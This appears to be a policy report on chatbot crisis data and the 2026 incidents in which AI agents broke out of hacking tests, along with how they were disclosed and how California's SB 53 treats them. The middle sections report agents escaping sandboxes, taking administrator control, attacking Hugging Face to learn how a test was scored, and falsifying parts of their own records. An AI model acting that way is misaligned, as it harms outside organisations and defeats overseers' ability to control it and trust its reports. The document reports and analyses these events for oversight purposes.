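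*OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked a Florida court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting, partly on the grounds that ChatGPT isn't a product. If judges accept that argument, plaintiffs could lose their product liability claims and some of their power to demand internal records.

A settlement can also keep data private. Trade groups led by TechNet, which represents technology companies, opposed SB 243 and argued that letting individuals sue encourages "non-public settlements".

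### When a record becomes evidence

The same lawsuits give companies a reason not to measure how many users are in crisis. In a negligence case, the plaintiff generally has to show that the company knew or should have known about the danger. An internal estimate that a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning is good evidence that the company knew.

Monitoring can also expose a company to lawsuits if it doesn't act on what it finds. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who died in April 2026, accuse OpenAI of failing to intervene although it could flag dangerous conversations, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school shooting, accusing it of not reporting the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme* from the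 Lithuanian news site tv3.lt. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim of "negligent undertaking", which broadly means taking on a task that protects others and doing it carelessly. A company that never tried to detect users in crisis would be less exposed to that claim.

Published disclosures can also be cited in lawsuits. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging mainly that it claimed its products were safe when they were not. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the complaints cite OpenAI's own admissions about an attack by its AI agents on another company. The states also argue that whistleblowers and internal watchdogs had made the dangers known. Florida filed a similar suit in June, so such claims are now before courts in nine states.

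None of this proves that a chatbot company has cancelled a study because of lawsuits. Such a decision would rarely become public, and a lawyer who advised it would have no reason to disclose the advice. Ignorance is also an imperfect defence, because a court can find that a company should have known.

OpenAI published its estimates while the Raines were suing it, so the fear of creating evidence isn't decisive. The Raines had already accused it of knowing about the danger, so one more document may have added little risk. The figures could also help OpenAI defend itself. If a family's lawyers told a jury about 1.2 million people a week, OpenAI's lawyers could answer that 99.85% of users showed no such signs and that the company had just cut bad replies by 65%. The rate of bad replies would have been much harder to use that way, which may be why the post leaves it out.

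### Later figures, and other companies'

OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests it runs on its models before each release. That commitment doesn't cover new estimates of how many users are in crisis, and OpenAI warned that any future measurements might not be comparable with the first ones.

In May 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks of self-harm or harm to others that become clear only over time. The company said that users in its internal tests had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries. That result matters because a safeguard that annoyed ordinary customers would cost OpenAI sales.

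Other companies' figures are hard to compare with OpenAI's. Anthropic, which didn't receive an FTC order, reported in June 2025 that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, were emotional, such as requests for personal advice or companionship. But Anthropic counted conversations, most of which involved no crisis, while OpenAI counted users who showed signs of one.

Figures from companionship services would probably be more informative than either. A legislative analysis of SB 243 cites an estimate that Character.ai's average user spends about two hours a day on the service. Even if every company that received an FTC order gave the agency a careful estimate, each could have defined attachment differently and set its own threshold for flagging.

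### What SB 243 makes companies count

SB 243 may produce the first regular public data on users in crisis. It covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. TechNet complained that an earlier definition included general-purpose models, and the final wording probably covers ChatGPT. The law applies to whoever offers the chatbot, while SB 53, California's law on frontier AI reports, is aimed at developers of the most powerful models.

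Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a companion chatbot can't operate without a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the operator must refer them to a service such as a crisis line. From 1 July 2027, operators must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention a yearly report containing:

- the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year
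- their protocols for detecting and responding to users' suicidal thoughts
- their protocols for stopping the chatbot from engaging with users about suicidal thoughts or actions

The office must post data from the reports on its website. The first reports will cover 2026, so companies should already be counting referrals. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims advises operators that they will need logs that can count referrals accurately, so the law should lead some companies to keep records they would not otherwise have kept.

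Referrals are a poor measure of danger. Suppose two chatbots each have 10,000 conversations in which a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and one gives a referral in 9,000 of them while the other does so in 3,000. The safer chatbot will report three times as many referrals, and a careless reader will think it is three times as dangerous. The law counts every referral, so one person who sees the same helpline message 50 times adds 50 to the total. It also doesn't require the number of users or conversations to be reported, so readers can't calculate a rate.

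California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025) describes an earlier version of the bill, from July 2025, that would have required operators to disclose more. They would have had to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. Readers could have used the first number to work out what share of detected cases led to a referral. The second would have roughly measured the chatbot's own contribution. The July version also required regular independent audits, with public summaries. TechNet and its allies objected that the reports and audits would add significant costs without much benefit to users.

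The bill no longer included either count or the audits when the governor signed it. The final law still requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", although it limits the report to referrals and protocols. That requirement may be left over from the earlier version.

People injured by an operator's violation of SB 243 can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. This gives companies a reason to issue referrals generously, which is probably good for users but will make the referral counts even harder to interpret.

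California brought back audits in September 2026 with SB 1119, which legislators named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that operators who admit children must assess and document the risks before they release a new or substantially changed companion chatbot. Operators therefore can't comply by choosing not to look for risks. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* says the law is also the first in the country to require independent child safety audits of these companies. OpenAI publicly supported the bill, according to Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). OpenAI had already paid for much of the testing that the law would now require of its competitors.

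## Who disclosed the 2026 breaches by AI agents, and when

In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into other organisations' computer systems, mostly during tests of how well the models could hack. In these tests, an agent tries to break into a practice target. Developers remove some of the model's safeguards and try to cut the agent off from the internet so that it can't reach real systems, but in these cases the agents reached them anyway.

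The events were similar, but the companies took different amounts of time to disclose them. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced an attack on itself within days. Anthropic took about eight months to disclose one of its incidents because nobody had noticed it.

### Hugging Face reports an unknown attacker

OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring software and published an account on 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent but said the company didn't know which model was behind it. The company advised users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords, and said it had reported the attack to law enforcement.

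OpenAI didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI says that it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an automated alert pointed its staff to odd activity on OpenAI's own network, which at first seemed unrelated. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on 21 July.

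Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*, counts the delay from the start of the attack. If OpenAI's chronology is right, the company told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, so nearly all of the ten days passed before anyone at OpenAI understood what had happened.

But staff had missed earlier chances to find out. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to the hacking test that later led to the Hugging Face attack, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of a shared software service. OpenAI made some fixes and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, the day before agents in those tests reached the internet.

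OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Its staff had noticed and recorded them, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise how important the agents' messages were. The public learned of the May activity only in August, after a much more serious attack led OpenAI to examine its records.

### Anthropic searches its own records

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began checking its own hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the announcement prompted the search. By 24 July, staff had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three, and neither had noticed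 the intrusion.

Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs, of which six, or about one in 23,500, were involved in the three incidents. The total was useful because developers rarely publish how much activity an incident count covers. But the first search had missed some transcripts, which Anthropic's staff found in August while gathering records for an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. These transcripts, found before METR had published any findings, contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

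Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, meaning that the main problem was the test setup and not the model's behaviour. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had acted recklessly and tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. It said its early analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

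OpenAI's first account also needed correction. In July, the company said its agents had attacked Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. METR later concluded that the attack's main purpose was to learn how the test's scoring software worked. Publishing early lets other companies check their own systems sooner, but some details are likely to change.

### Meta and Google confirm what reporters found

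The Information, a technology news site, first made Meta's incident public. Mann cited unnamed people in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* who said Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) dates Meta's confirmation to Wednesday 5 August. Fortune (2026) dates The Information's story to the Thursday, but also places it before the confirmation.

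NPR (2026) reported that Meta wouldn't give further details of what the model had done, so the claim that the model changed the victim's systems rests on an anonymous source. Anthropic described each of its first three incidents at length but didn't name the victims.

Google confirmed in September, after a press report, that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes a news report that the incidents happened during a test conducted by Irregular, a company that builds and runs hacking tests for AI developers.

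Irregular had also worked on the tests in which Meta's and Anthropic's models broke out. Anthropic notified Irregular, which began its own investigation, on 27 July. If Irregular then checked the tests it had run for other clients, Google could have learned of its own incidents well before September, though this is a guess. Because several developers used the same contractor, people outside each company could have known about its failures. Confidentiality agreements might explain why Irregular didn't announce them.

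### The late notice to Australia

OpenAI was much slower to report another incident. On 18 June, its agents were involved in a breach of a web portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the incident in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later.

Hugging Face already knew about the attack on its systems and had evidence pointing to OpenAI, so OpenAI had little to gain by keeping quiet. Companies may disclose faster when the victim already knows, which would explain the difference in speed. But OpenAI was also working through a very large number of records in August, and it may have needed time to establish what had happened at the portal.

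The table compares the disclosures. The delays run from the event to the first public account.

| Event | Who noticed | Who told the public first | Delay | What prompted disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, within days; OpenAI found its own role on 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July | 3–5 days; 8–10 days for OpenAI's role | Hugging Face detected the attack, then the two companies compared evidence |
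| Anthropic's first three incidents, from April | Anthropic, by 24 July | Anthropic, 30 July | 3–4 months for the earliest | A search that followed OpenAI's announcement |
| Anthropic's fourth incident, January | Anthropic, August | Anthropic, September | About 8 months | Gathering records for METR |
| Meta's incident, date unknown | Unknown | The Information, about 5 August | Unknown | A press report |
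| Google's incidents, May | Unknown | The press, September | About 4 months | A press report |
| Medicare portal, 18 June | OpenAI, August | Unknown; public by the Australian hearing on 6 October | At most 110 days; OpenAI told the government after 84 | OpenAI's discovery in August |

The British government's AI Security Institute reported another incident on 4 August, from its own tests of an Anthropic model. It isn't in the table because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

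The table lists only breaches that somebody found and made public. It would omit a breach that the victim missed and the developer never looked for, so the average delay across all breaches can't be calculated.

### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to investigate how its agents had behaved. METR and Redwood reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the agreement in unusual detail.

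Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the team free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate. The team interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. It also received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. It found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

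OpenAI had selected the first set of about 285 records by searching for signs of the intrusion, and it was incomplete. After the investigators pointed out what this approach could miss, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 records from a broader search, some of which they already had. To test whether this was enough, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had records from the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that these records covered a little over 90% of those agents' activity on the message board.

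Other limits were harder to overcome:

- OpenAI had locked away the main model involved, so the team couldn't question it or run new experiments on it.
- The team couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request data.
- The records were so long that the team relied heavily on AI agents to read them. These agents made mistakes, and they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.
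- The agents under investigation had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records. The investigators found no sign of larger changes but couldn't rule them out.

The scope of the investigation may matter more than any of these. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the investigation to 7–13 July. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the records it read date from 7 July or later. Both periods exclude the agents' activity in May and their later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The team also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident or its planned fixes. METR and Redwood could therefore describe what the agents did, but the account of how staff responded to the earlier warnings comes from OpenAI. That account is fairly believable, because a company has little reason to invent a decision that makes it look careless.

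OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise. In a footnote, METR says that it depends on good relationships with developers and worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. METR was a third party, but it was not fully independent in the sense Adan and colleagues describe, because OpenAI controlled its access and could remove material from its report.

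The security company CrowdStrike also helped OpenAI check its findings. OpenAI says it hired CrowdStrike and other experts to assist its lawyers. In the United States, companies can often keep work done for their lawyers confidential, so this kind of review may produce less public evidence than METR's.

Anthropic agreed to broader terms with METR. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. METR may read transcripts from outside the periods when the incidents happened, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it. The longer investigation should make it easier to find out whether the incidents were part of a pattern, a question that METR and Redwood's work at OpenAI didn't cover. Anthropic's own published assessment doesn't cover the British institute's incident, but the company says it plans to assess it.

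### Why a rival's disclosure makes silence riskier

A company that finds an incident nobody else knows about has to compare the harm from announcing it with the harm from being caught hiding it. Suppose announcing it would do the company 10 units of harm through bad publicity and legal trouble. If someone else exposed the incident, the harm would be 30 units, but the company thinks there is only a 20% chance of that. The expected harm from silence is then 6 units (20% of 30), so the company stays quiet.

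Now suppose a rival announces a similar incident. Reporters and politicians start asking every developer whether it has had one too, and the chance of exposure rises to 40%. A second announcement is also less shocking, so the company's loss from making one falls to 6. The expected loss from silence is now 12, so the company does better by disclosing. These figures are invented, but they show how one disclosure can lead to others even if the penalties stay the same.

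Hugging Face disclosed the attack because it needed to warn users about their access tokens, and it said it wanted to share what it had learned. It may also have seen a chance to promote its business. The company wrote that commercial AI models had refused to help analyse the attack, so it had used a model that anyone can download, the kind Hugging Face hosts. Nothing in the post shows that this motive mattered, and a company with exposed user credentials would probably have announced the breach anyway.

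OpenAI said it published its preliminary findings to help people defend computer systems and understand what models could now do. By then, Hugging Face had evidence pointing to OpenAI, so exposure was almost certain and OpenAI was mostly choosing how to present the news. The same post invited security teams to apply for its cyber-capable models, so advertising may have influenced the presentation, but it can't explain the timing of the announcement.

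Anthropic is the best example of one disclosure leading to another. It says OpenAI's announcement prompted the search that found its incidents. Two of the three victims hadn't noticed anything, so Anthropic could have kept quiet more easily than OpenAI. Anthropic could also compare itself favorably with OpenAI, and it listed several differences between their incidents, including that it had found its own and that its models had reached the internet through a connection left open by mistake.

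Still, Anthropic faced some outside pressure to publish. Before publishing its account, it had told Irregular and two of the victims, and any of them could have talked to a reporter. The Information's story about Meta appeared less than a week after Anthropic's account. Anthropic also supports coordinated limits on the pace of AI development, and in its later assessment it cited the incidents as part of the case for them. It has not said how much either consideration influenced its decision.

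Press reports revealed the incidents involving Meta and Google before either company did, though both may have been preparing announcements. If Meta knew of its incident when Anthropic published its post, it had about six days to disclose it after another company had taken the first wave of criticism. A rival's disclosure may reduce a company's reluctance to disclose its own incident without overcoming it.

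Regulation could have encouraged disclosure in two ways. Companies might already have had a legal duty to disclose, if these events met the definition in SB 53, California's frontier AI law, which OpenAI asked the state to amend. They might also have hoped to influence future rules by appearing cooperative. In August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter to Meta calling for federal standards for testing, containment and disclosure. The letter came after the first announcements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so it can't have caused them, but the companies could easily have predicted such demands.

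Planned share sales may also have influenced disclosure. The *Business Times* reported in August that OpenAI was heading for a public share sale. Investors can sue a company that hides a serious problem before such a sale, but the company may still want to wait because bad news could lower the share price. None of the companies mentioned either consideration in their statements. Meta and Google's parent company already have publicly traded shares and were no faster to disclose than the others. This is slight evidence that duties to investors did not drive these disclosures, though a single breach may be too small to matter to shareholders in companies of that size.

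### What happened to the companies that spoke

The companies imposed some of the setbacks on themselves. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after the incidents, while OpenAI had paused some of its own for two weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes other changes it made during August. These setbacks came more from having unsafe systems than from disclosing the incidents, since a company that kept its incidents secret would still have had to fix its systems.

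Anthropic's openness brought more questions. Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to the company on 10 August, and it replied two weeks later. In his next letter, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and complained that Anthropic had not released its logs. He also cited Anthropic's own chronology to point out that the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months and that the review began only after OpenAI's announcement.

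Casar also asked whether Anthropic could now confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic disclosed the fourth soon afterwards. It has said only that it found the incident in August, so it is unclear whether staff knew about it when they answered his first letter.

Casar used OpenAI's detailed report as a standard for Anthropic, asking whether the company would publish a report "of comparable depth" and whether its staff had also missed warnings like those OpenAI admitted missing. This resembles unraveling, since OpenAI's fuller account made the gaps in Anthropic's look worse. OpenAI gained some credit by comparison, but its report also gave politicians questions to ask its competitors. Anthropic could raise similar questions about OpenAI by publishing METR's broader investigation in full.

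OpenAI also faced inquiries. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. An Australian hearing on 6 October followed the late notice about the Medicare portal. Bernard and Hendrix reported that the eight states that sued OpenAI in October also cited the company's own admissions about an attack by its agents. This is where disclosure most clearly hurt OpenAI, because a less detailed report would have given the states less to quote.

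It is less clear that the inquiries punished OpenAI for speaking publicly. Its agents had carried out the most serious known attack, and Hugging Face had already made that attack public. Politicians would very likely have investigated even if OpenAI had published only a single paragraph, and they might have been angrier. Meta gave only a brief confirmation and still received a letter from a senator.

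The Federal Trade Commission's investigation is even weaker evidence. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was looking into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. If so, the disclosure didn't cause the investigation, although the agency may since have used what the companies published.

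Openness seems to have earned the companies some goodwill but no formal protection. METR praised OpenAI for inviting outsiders in, though it also had a reason to encourage other companies to do the same. Casar welcomed Anthropic's plan to work with METR but demanded more information. He did not offer the kind of protection found in American aviation, where a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can avoid a penalty.

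The Australian inquiry could encourage faster reporting if it treats the breach and the delay in reporting it separately. A penalty for the breach alone would cost OpenAI the same whether it told the government in August or September. A penalty that grew with each week of delay would give companies a reason to report incidents as soon as they found them, but also a reason not to look for them unless the law required them to.

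## California's law on frontier AI reports

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and required AI developers to report some safety incidents to the state. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July, officials decided that the attack was not a reportable incident under the law. OpenAI had no clear duty to report one of the year's most serious AI failures, largely because of how SB 53 defines an incident.

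### Who has to report, and what

SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes later rounds of training in this total. A model built with 8 × 10^25 operations and then trained further with another 3 × 10^25 would be covered.

The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that had more than $500 million in combined revenue with its affiliates in the previous calendar year. A developer with combined revenue of $400 million would have only the lighter duties, even if its model were the most capable in the world.

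| Information | Who must provide it | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A framework describing how the company manages catastrophic risks | Large frontier developers | The public | Yearly review; major changes published within 30 days |
| Basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses | All frontier developers | The public | By release |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and outside evaluators' involvement | Large frontier developers | The public | By release |
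| Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models | Large frontier developers | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), confidentially | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Cal OES, confidentially | 15 days after discovery |
| Critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | All frontier developers | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovery |

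A developer can put the information about a new model in its system card, so this part of the law mostly requires what companies with thorough cards were already doing. Developers may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but they must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The law lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including the thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous. The company chooses these thresholds and must follow its own framework.

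Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of a large frontier developer's yearly revenue, and far below what NHTSA can fine a company for failing to report crashes. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but SB 53 sets no penalty if they don't.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The definition of an incident depends partly on the law's definition of a catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do one of three things:

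- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A critical safety incident is then any of the following:

1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
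2. A catastrophic risk becomes a reality and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The first kind leaves out some serious thefts. If a foreign spy agency copied a developer's most dangerous model, the developer wouldn't have to report it as a theft of weights unless somebody was hurt.

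Legislators added the injury conditions late in the drafting, with amendments that limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to a California Assembly analysis from September 2025. But they also broadened the definition of a catastrophe. In July, the bill had set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an earlier Assembly analysis.

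SB 53's whistleblower protections use a slightly wider definition, which also includes theft of model weights that causes only property damage. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but doesn't change what companies have to report.

### Did the Hugging Face breach count?

The first three kinds are fairly easy to rule out. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, which excludes the first and third, even though OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense. The second comes closer to applying, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, but the known damage was far below $1 billion.

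The fourth kind has several conditions, all of which must hold. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, go through them and conclude that the answer is unclear.

The first question is whether the agents deceived OpenAI. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply used every available means to finish their task. In August, METR reported that agents had falsified parts of their records, which strengthened the case for deception. Someone would still have to show that the agents did this to get around OpenAI's controls or monitoring.

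People also disagree about whether the exception for tests applies. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exception is narrower, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking in a controlled environment and hadn't planned for an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording better, because the exception covers only tests designed to elicit "this behavior", which seems to mean deceiving the developer.

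The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena argue that a breach with limited financial damage and no injuries is far less severe than a disaster, and that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the harm it could do. But hundreds of agents attacked a real company without being instructed to, which is decent evidence that a more harmful attack is possible. The law also doesn't specify a baseline for "materially increased", so a developer could reach different answers depending on whether it compares the risk with its own earlier estimate or with the risk from its previous model.

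Cal OES took a firmer view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. METR published its findings 16 days later, so he spoke before the public knew about the falsified records. No court is known to have decided the question.

### How the definition decides what the state learns

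Small differences in the outcome of an escape can determine whether the state hears about it. The cases below are invented.

| What the escaped agents do | Does the developer have to report it? |
|---|---|
| Copy passwords and test answers, with nobody hurt | Only if every condition of the fourth kind holds |
| Shut down a hospital's computers, which injures one patient | Yes, as a loss of control that causes bodily injury |
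| Destroy $900 million of property, with nobody hurt | Only if every condition of the fourth kind holds |
| Destroy $1.1 billion of property | Yes, as a catastrophic risk that became a reality |

The agents could behave identically in the first two cases, and an engineer could learn much the same from both. The only difference might be the purpose of the computers the agents reached. The law therefore doesn't cover most near misses.

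The fourth kind is meant to catch some dangerous behaviour before it does harm, but a developer may have to investigate before it knows whether the behaviour meets the conditions. Arnold and Llerena object that it makes little sense to require this information before anyone files a report, because incident reports are supposed to produce it. They propose that developers report events that are unexpected, show advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or reveal failures of safety and security.

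The 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident, and the section on incident reports doesn't require developers to look for incidents. A developer with poor monitoring will therefore report less, just as a carmaker that collects little crash data reports less under NHTSA's order.

If the Hugging Face breach had counted as a reportable incident, OpenAI's report would have been due by 4 August, 15 days after the company discovered its role, and by then it had already told the public. A wider definition would have made more difference in late May, when OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission. A duty to report that within 15 days would have given the state a record by mid-June, about a month before the attack.

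That record might not have alarmed anyone, because an incident report need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Officials would probably have had to ask for much more detail to recognise the danger.

### A law meant to produce evidence

SB 53 is supposed to help legislators write later laws. In the bill's findings, the legislature says that voluntary reporting by some developers had not been consistent or sufficient, and that the government and the public need timely and accurate information. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which calls it "trust but verify". Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, expanded it to follow the recommendations of the governor's working group on AI (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency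 Measure*).

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a long study of how to put SB 53 into practice. The study describes the problem that the law is meant to ease. If governments act too early, they may get stuck with bad rules, but if they wait for better evidence, people may come to harm. Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies can check those disclosures.

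Checking compliance has been the weaker part of the law. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that may help. One sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and the other creates a state registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

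The injury and damage thresholds are also poorly suited to producing evidence. If an AI system injured more than 50 people, the government would almost certainly hear about it without a reporting law. The state would learn more from reports of smaller events that only the developer knows about.

The Carnegie study identifies several decisions that will affect how much California learns, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should prioritize incident reports. It also concludes that the state will need to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

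Some of the people who worked on the study have since moved to organisations with a stake in its findings. According to the study's notes, Michael Chen, one of the writers, now works for Cal OES, which receives the reports, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another writer, now works for Anthropic, which has to file them. Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, is now at OpenAI. Two other writers, Stephen Clare and Alasdair Phillips-Robins, have moved to Coefficient Giving, a funder, and Marta Ziosi is now at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. Those who changed jobs did their work on the study before they moved, according to the notes, apart from Ziosi, who is listed only as having started or conducted it at her previous institution. The moves show how small the group of experts on this law is, but they don't show that the study is biased.

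### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 and argued for uniform federal rules instead, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025). Anthropic supported the bill, though it also wanted federal standards.

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes a post in which the company proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for "potential serious incidents". By this it meant conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger protections against models getting around a developer's internal security controls.

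Required monitoring would fix a weakness in SB 53, because a developer can't report incidents it doesn't notice. However, the proposed description of a serious incident is narrow. It covers the attack on Hugging Face but might not cover the earlier warning signs inside OpenAI's systems.

OpenAI may have changed its position for several reasons. It had already received bad publicity for disclosing the breach, and a legal duty to disclose would put competitors that might otherwise stay quiet in the same position. It may also have expected California to tighten the law anyway and wanted to influence how. The request came a month after OpenAI learned how dangerous its unreleased models could be (Fortune, 2026), and the company may simply have changed its mind about what the law should require. All of these motives could have played a part, and the request alone isn't enough to tell which did.

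### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The complaint is based on the rule that a company must follow its own framework.

In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI said it would assess each new model for four risks: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would give each model a tier from one to three for each risk. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI gave no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

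OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had published results for these models under an older document, the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to serious risks. It described the newer framework as an explanation of how its practices fit specific legal requirements.

This is a reasonable answer for hacking, which the older framework covers. OpenAI had rated Astra "critical" for hacking, the highest level. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. If that is right, OpenAI left out the risk that its agents had just demonstrated at Hugging Face.

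Outsiders also can't tell whether OpenAI assessed loss of control and withheld the result or never did the assessment. Either could break the law, because a large frontier developer must follow its framework and publish summaries of the assessments it does under that framework.

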